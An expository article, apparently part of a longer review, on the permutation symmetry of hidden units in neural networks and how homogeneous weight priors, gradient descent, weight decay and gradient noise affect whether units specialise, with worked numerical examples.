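# Permutation symmetry of hidden units and learning under homogeneous weight priors

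## Hidden units, weight priors and the permutation symmetry

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a learning algorithm tunes to fit a set of examples. The network computes in layers, and the layers between the input and the output consist of hidden units. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed nonlinear function and passes on the result. All units in a layer do the same kind of computation, so swapping two of them, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. This property is called the permutation symmetry of the layer.

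On its own, the symmetry is little more than a matter of how the units are labeled. It affects learning when the algorithm also starts with no distinction between units. A wide layer is useful because its units can respond to different features of the input. If all of them start in the same condition and receive the same corrections, they remain identical, and a layer of a thousand units is no more useful than a single unit. This problem arises when choosing initial weights and, less visibly, in Bayesian methods, which keep a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single setting.

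### What a swap does to the weights

One hidden layer is enough to show the symmetry. With an input vector $x$ and $M$ hidden units, the network's output is

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{M} v_j\,\varphi(w_j\cdot x).$$

Here $w_j$ is the vector of incoming weights of unit $j$, $v_j$ is its outgoing weight, and $\varphi$ is the fixed activation function. Common choices are tanh, an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1, and ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Many networks also add a constant, the bias, to each weighted sum, which the formula covers if $x$ has an extra entry equal to 1.

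A network has two ReLU units with incoming weights $w_1=(1,2)$ and $w_2=(3,-1)$ and outgoing weights $v_1=2$ and $v_2=-1$. For the input $x=(1,1)$ the weighted sums are 3 and 2, both positive, so the output is $2\cdot 3-1\cdot 2=4$. Exchanging the units gives $w_1=(3,-1)$, $w_2=(1,2)$, $v_1=-1$ and $v_2=2$. The output is still $-1\cdot 2+2\cdot 3=4$, and it is unchanged for every other input too, because the exchange only reorders the terms of the sum. The outgoing weights must be exchanged along with the incoming ones. Exchanging only $w_1$ and $w_2$ gives $2\cdot 2-1\cdot 3=1$, so the network computes a different function.

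For any number of units, stack the incoming weights as the rows of a matrix $W$ and the outgoing weights in a vector $v$, so that $f(x)=v^\top\varphi(Wx)$. A permutation matrix $P$ has a single 1 in each row and each column and zeros elsewhere, and multiplying by it reorders the rows of whatever stands to its right. Replace $W$ by $PW$ and $v$ by $Pv$:

$$(Pv)^\top\varphi(PWx)=v^\top P^\top P\,\varphi(Wx)=v^\top\varphi(Wx).$$

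The first step works because $\varphi$ acts on each entry separately, so the reordering can come before or after it. The second works because $P^\top$ undoes the reordering, which makes $P^\top P$ the identity matrix. Rochussen (2024), in *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks*, writes the same identity for a layer deep inside a network, biases included, by inserting $P^\top P$ between one layer's output and the next layer's weights. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) notes that in transformers, the design behind current language models, whole attention heads (parallel sub-units that each combine information from different positions in a text) can be swapped in the same way.

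### How many copies of a network there are

$M$ units can stand in $M!$ orders, so every setting of the weights has up to $M!$ versions that compute the same function. Some activation functions add more. tanh is odd, meaning that $\varphi(-z)=-\varphi(z)$, so reversing the sign of all of a unit's weights, incoming and outgoing, changes nothing: the two minus signs cancel. Each unit allows this flip independently of the others, which multiplies the count by $2^M$. In a network with several hidden layers the counts multiply again, giving

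$$\prod_{l} 2^{M_l}\,M_l!$$

for layers of $M_l$ tanh units. These numbers grow absurdly fast. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, give 3.7 billion copies for a single layer of ten units, and two such layers already have about $1.4\times10^{19}$. For one layer of 128 tanh units Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry*, put the figure at $1.31\times10^{254}$.

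ReLU units have no sign-flip symmetry, but multiplying a unit's incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number does not change the network's function. This gives a continuous family of equivalent networks. The factor $M!$ applies to any activation function, as long as all the units in the layer share it.

Robert Hecht-Nielsen described the permutation symmetry in 1990 and asked whether two tanh networks can compute the same function only if they differ by swaps and sign flips of hidden units. In 1992, Héctor Sussmann showed that this is true for networks with one hidden layer, provided they are irreducible, meaning that no network with fewer hidden units computes the same function. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) lists the ways a network can be reducible: a unit has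 zero outgoing weight, a unit has zero incoming weight and so a constant output, or two units have the same incoming weights and bias up to a change of sign.

Swaps and flips give $2^M M!$ versions of an irreducible tanh network's weights, all of them different points in weight space. Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026) prove in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* that no combination of swaps and flips, other than doing nothing, maps irreducible weights to themselves. If a swap did, the two units that changed places would need equal incoming weights up to sign, which irreducibility rules out. Fefferman and Markel (1993), in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output*, proved a result like Sussmann's for tanh networks with many layers, under conditions that hold for generic weights. For ReLU networks, Zhao and colleagues describe further cases of different weights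 giving the same function that neither swaps nor rescaling explain.

Since the permuted copies of a weight setting all compute the same function, a learner needs to find only one of them. *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces* (Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen, 1993) identifies regions of weight space that represent every function the network can compute, without the repetition. An algorithm that improves a single weight setting step by step can ignore these regions without loss, because it can settle on whichever copy is nearest.

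The networks that matter most for specialisation are the ones that Sussmann's theorem leaves out. Suppose that all the units have the same incoming weights $w$. Then

$$\sum_{j} v_j\,\varphi(w\cdot x)=\Big(\sum_j v_j\Big)\varphi(w\cdot x),$$

and one unit with the summed outgoing weight would do. If the outgoing weights agree as well, the network is in a symmetric state, and reordering the units gives back the very same point. Such points fill a vanishingly small part of weight space: a random choice of weights lands on one with probability zero. Farrugia-Roberts warns against dismissing redundant networks on that ground, since learning does not choose weights at random. They also sit in conspicuous places. Brea, Simsek and colleagues (2019), in *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles*, consider paths that lead from one best-fitting network to its swapped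 copy, and on those paths they find points where two units coincide and the training error is level to first order, though it still falls in some directions.

### Priors, posteriors and exchangeability

A Bayesian treatment of learning starts with a prior, a probability distribution $p(\theta)$ over all the weights $\theta$ that expresses what is plausible before any data arrive. The data $D$ then enter through the likelihood $p(D\mid\theta)$, the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to the observed examples. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution over weights after the update:

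$$p(\theta\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}.$$

A homogeneous prior gives every weight in a layer the same distribution, independently of the others. The usual case is an isotropic Gaussian with mean zero and one variance $\sigma^2$ for the whole layer. Its density depends on the weights only through the sum of their squares, so reordering the weights doesn't change it. In the two-unit example, the squares of the incoming weights add up to 15 both before and after the swap.

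A distribution over hidden units is exchangeable if relabelling the units leaves it unchanged. Every homogeneous prior is exchangeable, but the converse is false. For example, a prior that makes any two units unlikely to have similar weights is exchangeable because it treats all units alike, but it is not homogeneous because the units' weights are not independent.

An exchangeable prior gives an exchangeable posterior. The likelihood depends on the weights only through the function that the network computes, so relabelling the hidden units does not change it. If relabelling does not change the prior either, it does not change the posterior. Wiese and colleagues state this for the priors in common use, and it holds for any dataset. Every hidden unit therefore has the same marginal posterior distribution, and so the same average weights, however much data there is.

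An inhomogeneous prior has parameters that differ between weights or units, so that the units are no longer interchangeable. If the first unit's incoming weights have variance 1, the second unit's have variance 4, and everything else stays homogeneous, then the original arrangement of the example, with $(1,2)$ on the first unit and $(3,-1)$ on the second, has about 6.5 times the prior density of the swapped one. The two arrangements have equal likelihoods, so the ratio of their posterior densities is the same, however much data there is. Such a prior makes some copies less probable but does not remove them, which is why Rochussen calls such remedies "soft".

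### A distribution over units and a draw from it

A prior can treat all hidden units alike even though the units in a network sampled from it differ. An isotropic Gaussian, for example, gives every weight of every unit the same distribution, but two units sampled independently from it have identical weights with probability zero.

Ordinary training starts from randomly drawn weights. Roberts and Yaida (2021) explain in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* that setting all the initial weights to zero preserves the permutation symmetry, so every layer behaves as if it had a single unit, whereas sampling each weight independently from one distribution breaks the symmetry. *Numerical Stability and Initialization*, a section of the online book *Dive into Deep Learning*, measures the effect of random initialization in a layer of 16 ReLU units with 20 inputs, using 64 random examples. It computes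 the gradient for each unit's incoming weights, which determines their first update in training. When all the incoming weights shared one value and all the outgoing weights shared another, the largest difference between two units' gradients was 0.00. With random weights at the same scale, it was between 0.09 and 0.21, depending on which of four software libraries ran the code.

Other learners store a belief about each weight, typically a mean and a variance, instead of a single number, and the natural initial belief is the prior distribution itself. Message passing, in which the parts of a model exchange local summaries of belief, is a leading example. With a homogeneous prior, the stored means are all zero and the stored variances are all equal, so the learner's state is as symmetric as if every weight had been set to the same constant. A rule that updates all units in the same way then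 keeps their beliefs identical.

Learning can start from the prior distribution, as exact Bayesian updating does, provided the learner can represent enough of the posterior. Suppose a network has two tanh units with a single input and outgoing weights fixed at 1, and the data show beyond doubt that one incoming weight is 1 and the other is 3. Under an exchangeable prior, the posterior puts half its probability on the arrangement (1, 3) and half on (3, 1). Any draw from this posterior is a correct network with two different units. The average weight, however, is 2 for both units, and a network with those weights returns 1.93 at input 1, where the correct value is 1.76. The posterior captures the difference between the units only through the dependence between their weights (if one is 1, the other is 3). A learner that stores a separate belief for each unit cannot represent this dependence.

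### Specialisation and overlap

Specialisation means that hidden units come to represent different features. To measure it, researchers compare the directions of weight vectors by their overlap, the normalised inner product

$$q_{ij}=\frac{w_i\cdot w_j}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert w_j\rVert}.$$

An overlap of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. The units with weights $(1,2)$ and $(3,-1)$ have overlap $1/\sqrt{50}$, or about 0.14.

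Hidden units can have low overlap without having specialised. Two independent Gaussian vectors with $d$ entries typically have an overlap of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, $d$ is 784 and the overlap is about 0.04, so the units of a freshly initialised layer are nearly orthogonal before they have learned anything. Specialisation can be measured in a teacher-student setting, where a student network learns from data labelled by a teacher network. The right features are then known in advance, and the overlap between a student unit and a teacher unit shows how far the student has found them. Suppose the teacher has two orthogonal units. If both student units point halfway between them, each has overlap 0.71 with each teacher unit, and the two student units have overlap 1 with each other. The student has then found only the average direction of the two features. When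 the student specialises, each of its units has overlap 1 with a different teacher unit and 0 with the other. Which student unit matches which teacher unit is arbitrary, because the permutation symmetry makes both assignments equally good.

That arbitrariness causes the difficulty. Both assignments fit the data equally well, so a learner that begins exactly midway between them needs something other than the data to break the tie. This can be an accident of the initial weights, a prior that differs between units, or a deliberate asymmetry in the network's wiring. Whether the hidden units overcome the symmetry and specialise depends on where the first difference between them comes from, whether that difference, which may be very small, grows or shrinks during learning, and how many examples it takes to grow.

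## Exact arguments: why identical units stay identical

Hidden units that start identical can separate only if some step of the learner's update rule treats one unit differently from another. Many common rules have no such step, and a short proof shows that under these rules the units stay identical regardless of the amount of data or the length of training. The proof doesn't cover units that start almost identical. Their small differences may grow or die out, depending on the curvature of the loss around the symmetric state.

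### Update rules that commute with relabelling

Let $\theta=(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M)$ be the state of the learner, where $\theta_j$ holds everything it stores about unit $j$. In ordinary training this is the pair $(w_j,v_j)$ of incoming and outgoing weights. In a Bayesian method it may be a mean and a variance for each of those weights. A relabelling $\pi$ puts the $M$ entries in another order, and $\pi\theta$ is the reordered state. The update rule $U$ turns the current state into the next one. It commutes with relabelling if

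$$U(\pi\theta)=\pi\,U(\theta)\quad\text{for every }\pi,$$

which means that relabelling before the update gives the same result as relabelling after it.

In a symmetric state all the entries are equal, so $\pi\theta=\theta$ and

$$\pi\,U(\theta)=U(\pi\theta)=U(\theta).$$

If all entries of $\theta$ are equal, no reordering changes $U(\theta)$, so its entries are equal too, and the same holds for every later state. The proof also works for two units in a larger layer. If $\theta_1=\theta_2$, taking $\pi$ to be the swap of units 1 and 2 shows that they stay equal whatever the other units do.

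Gradient descent is a rule of this kind. Relabelling leaves the loss $L$ unchanged, so $L(\pi\theta)=L(\theta)$, and differentiating both sides gives $\nabla L(\pi\theta)=\pi\nabla L(\theta)$. A step $U(\theta)=\theta-\eta\nabla L(\theta)$ with learning rate $\eta$ then commutes with $\pi$. The gradients of a network with one hidden layer make the reason visible:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}=v_j\,\mathbb{E}\big[e(x)\,\varphi'(w_j\cdot x)\,x\big],\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j}=\mathbb{E}\big[e(x)\,\varphi(w_j\cdot x)\big].$$

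Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data and $e(x)$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output. Because $e(x)$ is the same for all units, units with equal weights receive equal corrections.

If every weight of a tanh network is zero, the gradient for the incoming weights vanishes because $v_j=0$, and the gradient for the outgoing weights vanishes because $\tanh 0=0$, so only an output bias can learn. If instead all incoming weights equal one nonzero constant and all outgoing weights another, the units do learn, but they receive the same updates and stay identical. The entries of their shared vector $w$ can differ, since each belongs to a different input, but the layer computes $Mv\,\varphi(w\cdot x)$ and so can learn only one feature. Units with equal incoming weights but different outgoing weights do not stay identical, because the factor $v_j$ makes their gradients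 differ.

Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, prove that stochastic gradient descent commutes with relabelling, and argue that the same holds with momentum and for Adam. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from small random batches of examples, but this randomness does not separate identical units because they all receive the same batch. Identical units are separated by randomness that differs from unit to unit, such as dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each step. Two identical units then receive different updates as soon as one is on and the other off.

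The symmetric states form a flat subspace of the weight space, and training can neither leave it nor easily enter it. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) prove in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* that units that start equal stay equal under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They also prove that if all units start different, no two become equal in finite time, although they may keep approaching each other. For a smooth loss, the second result follows from the first, because two paths of the flow cannot merge, and a path that entered the subspace would have to merge with one that had always been inside it.

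If each unit has a single weight, the line $w_1=w_2$ divides the plane of weights in two, and the flow cannot cross it. This does no harm in an ordinary network, because each side is a relabelled copy of the other. The barrier matters in equivariant networks, whose weights are constrained so that the output transforms along with the input. For example, rotating a molecule rotates the predicted forces. Xie and Smidt (2025), in *A Tale of Two Symmetries*, prove that such constraints can make the two sides inequivalent while leaving the barrier in place. Each side then has its own minimum, and one may be worse than the other. Xie and Smidt found such inferior minima in small teacher-student tests, and lifting the constraints during training sometimes solved the problem.

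Xie and Smidt also apply the principle of symmetric criticality from physics. At a symmetric state the gradient is symmetric, so it has no component that would make the units differ. If the loss is also stationary within the symmetric subspace, the whole gradient is zero. Copying the best single unit $M$ times and dividing its outgoing weight equally among the copies therefore gives a symmetric fixed point of the $M$-unit network.

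### Starting from relabelled weights

The commuting property also applies when the units start out different. Applying the rule $s$ times gives $U^s(\pi\theta)=\pi\,U^s(\theta)$, so relabelling the units at the start relabels them in the same way at the end. For example, if one run ends with unit 1 responding to edges and unit 2 to colours, the same run with the two units' initial weights exchanged ends with unit 1 responding to colours and unit 2 to edges.

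Laurent and colleagues conclude that all $M!$ copies of a solution are equally likely outcomes when the initial weights within each layer are independent and identically distributed. A start and its relabelled version are then equally probable, and so are the solutions they lead to. This is also true with random batches, because the argument holds for each sequence of batches separately.

Each run can therefore produce fully specialised units while the distribution over runs remains exchangeable. Laurent and colleagues trained many copies of a small network on data about the energy efficiency of buildings and compared the distributions of two hidden units' final weights across runs. A statistical test did not detect a difference between the two distributions when the units kept their original labels. They call the distribution of final weights the posterior, but gradient descent does not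 sample from the exact Bayesian posterior.

### Exchangeable posteriors and the average network

Bayes' rule also commutes with relabelling, so an exchangeable prior gives an exchangeable posterior. All units therefore have the same posterior mean incoming weights $\bar w$ and outgoing weight $\bar v$. A network built from these means computes $M\bar v\,\varphi(\bar w\cdot x)$, which a single unit could compute. For tanh units with a zero-mean Gaussian prior, reversing the signs of all of a unit's weights leaves both the prior and the likelihood unchanged. Both means are therefore zero, and the hidden layer of the averaged network contributes nothing, however informative the data.

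Exact Bayesian prediction avoids this because it averages the outputs of whole networks, $\int f_\theta(x)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta$. Every relabelled copy gives the same output, so Laurent and colleagues can write the integral as $M!$ times an integral over networks whose units are in one fixed order. In the earlier example of two tanh units with weights 1 and 3 in unknown order, both orders give the correct output, so the average of their outputs is also correct.

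The problem arises when a learner replaces the posterior with a product $q_1(\theta_1)\cdots q_M(\theta_M)$ of separate beliefs about the units. The invariance proof then applies to the beliefs, so a homogeneous prior and a common update rule keep them equal throughout learning. A draw can still give the units different values, but each unit's value is drawn independently. If each unit in the example takes the value 1 or 3 with equal probability, half of all draws are (1, 1) or (3, 3), which are wrong networks with two identical units.

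The averaged weights, being the posterior mean, have the smallest expected squared error of any estimate, but Semerjian (2025), in *Some observations on the ambivalent role of symmetries in Bayesian inference problems*, argues that squared error is the wrong measure here. Suppose two unknown numbers are drawn independently from the same distribution, and the data are their sum, 4, and the sum of their squares, 10. The numbers must be 1 and 3, in unknown order. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is (2, 2), which has a squared error of 2 in either order, although the data determine the two values exactly. Semerjian treats the general case of $N$ numbers and the sums of their first $N$ powers, where the estimate is again the same average for every number.

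The remedy is a distance that ignores relabelling. For an estimate $\hat S$ of an unknown $S$, and an ordinary distance $d$, it is

$$d_G(S,\hat S)=\min_{\pi}\,d(\pi S,\hat S).$$

By this measure the estimate (1, 3) has no error, whichever number came first. Semerjian describes such a symmetry as blurring the unknown quantity, since the data can determine $S$ only up to a relabelling.

Semerjian's main application, recovering an $n\times r$ matrix $X$ from a noisy version of $XX^\top$, is close to a neural network. The columns of $X$ behave like hidden units, because a network of $r$ units with activation $z^2$, incoming weights $X_1,\dots,X_r$ and outgoing weights of 1 computes $\sum_\mu (X_\mu\cdot x)^2=x^\top XX^\top x$, which depends on the weights only through $XX^\top$. If the entries of $X$ have independent identical priors, the posterior mean of $X$ has $r$ equal columns. If the prior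 is also symmetric around zero, the posterior mean is zero.

Measuring the error with $d_G$ requires matching the columns of the estimate to those of the truth, which a computer can do efficiently. Finding the best estimate under $d_G$ is much harder, because it is in general no longer an average of individual weights, which is what belief propagation and related algorithms compute. Belief propagation still works in community detection, where the task is to sort the nodes of a network into groups whose names are arbitrary, when the number of groups is fixed. Its equations have a symmetric solution, in which every node is equally likely to be in each group, and other solutions, one for each way of naming the groups. Any of these other solutions gives a good estimate. Semerjian leaves open whether this approach can work when the number of interchangeable columns grows in proportion to $n$,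 which for a neural network would mean a hidden layer about as wide as its input.

### When small differences grow

The invariance proof applies only to exactly identical units. If units start slightly apart, the curvature of the loss determines whether they come together or separate. This curvature is easiest to calculate for a committee machine, $f(x)=\sum_j\varphi(w_j\cdot x)$, with target $t(x)$ and loss $L=\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[(f-t)^2]$.

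Put every unit at the same weight vector $w$, then move unit $j$ by a small amount $\delta_j$. Choose the moves so that $\sum_j\delta_j=0$, which leaves the average unit in place and changes only the differences. To second order,

$$\varphi\big((w+\delta_j)\cdot x\big)=\varphi(w\cdot x)+\varphi'(w\cdot x)\,\delta_j\cdot x+\tfrac12\varphi''(w\cdot x)\,(\delta_j\cdot x)^2.$$

In the sum over units the first-order terms cancel, so the output changes by $\Delta f=\tfrac12\varphi''(w\cdot x)\sum_j(\delta_j\cdot x)^2$. The loss changes by $\mathbb{E}[(f-t)\Delta f]+\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[(\Delta f)^2]$, and the last term is of fourth order in the moves. What remains is

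$$\Delta L\approx\tfrac12\sum_j\delta_j^\top C\,\delta_j,\qquad C=\mathbb{E}\big[(f-t)\,\varphi''(w\cdot x)\,xx^\top\big].$$

Weight decay, a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j\lVert w_j\rVert^2$ that keeps weights small, changes $C$ into $C+\lambda I$. Its first-order effect on the differences also cancels.

Under gradient flow each small difference obeys $\dot\delta_j=-(C+\lambda I)\,\delta_j$. If all the eigenvalues of $C+\lambda I$ are positive, differences between units shrink, and a symmetric fixed point is attractive with respect to them. If any eigenvalue is negative, differences along its eigenvector grow exponentially, and the smaller they are at the start, the longer they take to become visible.

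When $\varphi$ is convex (curves upwards), spreading the units around their average raises the output for every input. This helps where the output is too low and hurts where it is too high, and the sign of $C$ in each direction depends on which effect is larger. For linear units, $\varphi''=0$, so $C=0$. The output then depends only on the sum of the weight vectors, so equal and unequal units with the same sum fit the data equally well, and any weight decay draws the units together.

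ReLU units have no curvature except at the kink, so only inputs with $w\cdot x=0$ contribute to $C$. All the units output zero at these inputs, so $C$ depends only on the target there. If the target is positive at these inputs, the units separate.

As an example, take two units with $\varphi(z)=z^2$, two independent standard Gaussian inputs, and the target $t=x_1^2+x_2^2$. Units with weights $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ fit it exactly. Now put both units at $(a,0)$. The error is $f-t=cx_1^2-x_2^2$ with $c=2a^2-1$, and since $\mathbb{E}[x_i^4]=3$ and $\mathbb{E}[x_1^2x_2^2]=1$, the loss is

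$$L=\tfrac12\,(3c^2-2c+3).$$

It is smallest at $c=\tfrac13$, which gives $a=\sqrt{2/3}$ and $L=\tfrac43$. The gradient with respect to the second weight is zero as well, because it contains odd powers of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Both units at $(\sqrt{2/3},\,0)$ therefore form a symmetric fixed point. With $\varphi''=2$, the off-diagonal entries of $C$ vanish and the diagonal ones are

$$C_{11}=2\big(\tfrac13\cdot3-1\big)=0,\qquad C_{22}=2\big(\tfrac13-3\big)=-\tfrac{16}{3}.$$

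The state is unstable along the second axis. Moving the units to $(a,\varepsilon)$ and $(a,-\varepsilon)$ lowers the loss by about $\tfrac{16}{3}\varepsilon^2$. Increasing $\varepsilon$ further and adjusting $a$ leads to the weights $(0.71,\,0.71)$ and $(0.71,\,-0.71)$, where the loss is zero and the weight vectors are at right angles.

This activation function has more symmetry than most. The output is $x^\top W^\top Wx$, where the rows of $W$ are the units' weight vectors, so replacing $W$ by $OW$ for any orthogonal matrix $O$ leaves the output unchanged. These transformations include swapping the units and mixing them continuously. The curvature along the first axis is zero because slightly lengthening one unit and shortening the other is, to first order, a mixing of this kind. Every perpendicular pair of unit-length weight vectors also gives the same output, so the units settle at $(0.71,\,\pm0.71)$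 as readily as at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Units with a generic activation function lack this continuous symmetry, and in a teacher-student test they can match the teacher's units individually.

### Duplicated units as saddles and as local minima

The symmetric state is not always unstable. Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, analyse networks with one output in which training also adjusts the outgoing weights. They start with a smaller network at a critical point, where the gradient is zero, and replace one of its units with two copies. The original unit has incoming weights $u$ and outgoing weight $\zeta$. Both copies have incoming weights $u$, and their outgoing weights are $s\zeta$ and $(1-s)\zeta$. The network computes the same function for every value of $s$. The gradient also remains zero, because the gradient for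 each copy's incoming weights is the old one multiplied by $s$ or $1-s$. Duplicating a unit therefore produces a line of critical points, and the two copies have identical weights at $s=\tfrac12$.

Along the difference between the copies' incoming weights, the curvature is proportional to $s(1-s)A$, where

$$A=\zeta\,\mathbb{E}\big[e(x)\,\varphi''(u\cdot x)\,xx^\top\big]$$

is the matrix $C$ with the outgoing weight included. Suppose the smaller network is at a strict local minimum. If all eigenvalues of $A$ are positive, Fukumizu and Amari prove that the points with $s$ between 0 and 1 are local minima of the larger network, and the rest of the line consists of saddles, from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. If all are negative, the points with $s$ below 0 or above 1 are the minima instead. If the eigenvalues have both signs, every point on the line is a saddle.

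Fukumizu and Amari's numerical example has one input, two hidden units and a logistic activation function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. They generated 100 slightly noisy examples from a target that two such units can represent. The best single unit had outgoing weight 0.984 and incoming weight 0.475, and $A$ was 1.910. Two copies with outgoing weight 0.492 each should therefore form a local minimum, and the error was higher at all one million nearby points they tried. Gradient descent from any point close enough to this state makes the units more alike, although two different units would fit far better.

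With one input and no bias, $A$ is a single number and always has a definite sign. With more inputs it is a matrix, and a trap at $s=\tfrac12$ requires all its eigenvalues to be positive. In a second test, with two inputs and tanh units, Fukumizu and Amari found eigenvalues of both signs in many cases and a definite sign for some data sets. They could not say in general when each case occurs. Even the traps can be temporary when training uses one example at a time, because random fluctuations move the weights along the flat line until they reach its saddle part. The training error stays on a long plateau while this happens.

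The same matrix can guide the construction of a network. The method in *Splitting Steepest Descent for Growing Neural Architectures* (2019) starts with a small network and splits selected units into two nearby copies. The smallest eigenvalue of the matrix determines whether a split can lower the loss, and its eigenvector gives the direction in which to separate the copies. When no eigenvalue is negative, the obstacle is the same as in Fukumizu and Amari's example. *Steepest Descent Neural Architecture Optimization* (2020) explains that gradient descent then pushes the copies back together, however many there are, and proposes signed splitting, which allows negative outgoing weights. In Fukumizu and Amari's terms, signed splitting uses values of $s$ outside the range from 0 to 1, where the curvature changes sign.

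Brea and colleagues construct paths between swapped networks that pass through points where two units coincide. They call these points permutation saddles when the loss decreases away from them, and they find examples in a small function-fitting network and in a multilayer network that classifies handwritten digits. If the next layer has $n$ units, each saddle belongs to an $n$-dimensional plateau of critical points, because only the sums of the two units' outgoing weights matter. The plateau also connects to every other ordering of the layer without any change in loss. If all of one copy's outgoing weights are shifted to the other, the first copy no longer affects the output, so its incoming weights can change freely until they match those of a third unit, which it can then replace.

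Several directions can lead downhill from such a point, since $C$ may have several negative eigenvalues. If the quadratic example has a third input and the target $x_1^2+x_2^2+x_3^2$, the best symmetric state has curvature $-\tfrac{20}{3}$ along both the second and third axes. Brea and colleagues' statement that there is at most one such direction therefore does not hold in general.

Duplicating one unit of a critical network with $M-1$ units produces many such points in a layer of $M$ units. There are $M-1$ choices of the unit to duplicate and $M!/2$ distinct ways to arrange the result, which gives $(M-1)/2$ times as many arrangements as an ordinary minimum has. For ten units the factor is 4.5, and merging more than one pair adds further points.

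Şimşek and colleagues compare such counts with the number of flat pieces in the set of perfect solutions. If three units suffice for a perfect fit and the network has four, the solutions form 60 connected pieces. In 24 of them one unit has zero outgoing weight, and in the other 36 two units share their incoming weights. When a network has only a few more units than it needs, pieces made of imperfect critical points outnumber the perfect ones. With many spare units, the perfect ones are more numerous. In a test with a four-unit teacher and 50 random starts, students with five units reached a perfect fit from only a fraction of the starts, while students with 45 units did so consistently. The counts are consistent with this result but do not prove that permutation saddles caused the failures, because the number of critical points does not determine how often training comes near one.

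### Weight decay and noisy gradients

Weight decay adds $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue of $C$, so it always favours equal units. Ziyin (2024), in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, proves a general theorem about this. It covers any loss that stays the same when the weights are reflected in a mirror, and swapping two units is such a reflection, with the states in which the two are equal as the mirror. One part of the theorem restates the invariance result: on the mirror the gradient has no component that leads away from it. Another part concerns the data loss $L_0$, without the penalty. Take two different units with weights $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ and replace both by their average. This reduces the penalty by $\tfrac{\lambda}{4}\lVert\theta_a-\theta_b\rVert^2$, so averaging lowers the total loss whenever

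$$\lambda>\frac{4\,\big[L_0(\text{averaged})-L_0(\text{original})\big]}{\lVert\theta_a-\theta_b\rVert^2}.$$

(Ziyin writes the penalty as $\gamma\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, so $\gamma$ is half of $\lambda$.) The threshold depends on the two units. Even if averaging them improves a particular network, the best network may still have unequal units.

In the quadratic example at $\lambda=4$, the units $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have a total loss of 4, and averaging them reduces it to 3.5. But two shorter perpendicular units, each with squared length $\tfrac12$, have a loss of 3, which is lower than the 3.33 of the best symmetric state. The curvature along the second axis at the best symmetric state is $-\tfrac{16}{3}+\tfrac{2}{3}\lambda$, since weight decay also shifts the state. It remains negative until $\lambda=8$, where the weights of the best network reach zero, so weight decay makes the units in this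 network equal only by shrinking them to zero.

Ziyin's theorem also shows that if the curvature of $L_0$ has a lower bound, then with enough weight decay every minimum of the total loss lies on the mirror. A short proof is that a large enough $\lambda$ makes the total loss strictly convex, so it has only one minimum. The relabelled copy of a minimum is also a minimum, so the two must coincide. The same reasoning applies to every symmetry of the network. In a tanh network, reversing the signs of a unit's weights must also leave the single minimum unchanged, so those weights must be zero. Weight decay strong enough for this proof would therefore leave a tanh network with no working hidden units.

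Weaker weight decay can make units equal without removing them. For the loss $(w_1+w_2-1)^2+\gamma(w_1^2+w_2^2)$, Ziyin notes that every positive $\gamma$ gives equal, nonzero weights, $w_1=w_2=1/(2+\gamma)$. In this linear case, the data term depends only on the sum of the weights, so making them equal does not worsen the fit. Ziyin also trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs and recorded the activity of 128 units in a late layer on 2,000 test images. With a weight-decay coefficient of 0.001, the units formed blocks with strongly correlated activity, while such blocks were rare without weight decay. This agrees with the theory, but correlated activity is weaker evidence than equal weights, because different weights can produce similar responses.

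Noise in the gradient can also draw units together, even where the average curvature would separate them. Consider a small difference $z$ between two units along one direction. If $h$ is the curvature on the current batch, including weight decay, one step of stochastic gradient descent gives $z\to(1-\eta h)z$. Ziyin shows that $z$ shrinks to zero, with probability approaching one, exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log|1-\eta h|\big]<0,$$

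assuming that the rest of the network changes slowly. Suppose $h$ is $-12$ on half of the batches and $10$ on the other half. The average is $-1$, so full-batch gradient descent separates the units. At a learning rate of 0.05, however, the two kinds of batch multiply the difference by 1.6 and 0.5. One batch of each kind reduces it to 80% of its size, and in a typical run the units become identical. Below a learning rate of $1/60$ the product of the two factors exceeds 1, and the units separate again.

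## Statistical-physics calculations: how much data it takes for units to specialise

The curvature calculation applies to one loss function at one symmetric state. But the loss depends on the training examples, and a small set may not contain enough information to tell several hidden units apart. Statistical physics can be used to calculate how many examples are enough. There is usually a threshold below which learning typically treats all units alike and above which different units match different features.

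### Overlaps and the free entropy

The calculations use the teacher-student setting with random inputs. Teacher and student have the same architecture, with $M$ hidden units each, so a perfect fit exists. Each input has $d$ independent entries. The number of examples $n$ and the input dimension $d$ grow together with the sample ratio $\alpha=n/d$ held fixed, so random fluctuations average out and a few numbers describe the result.

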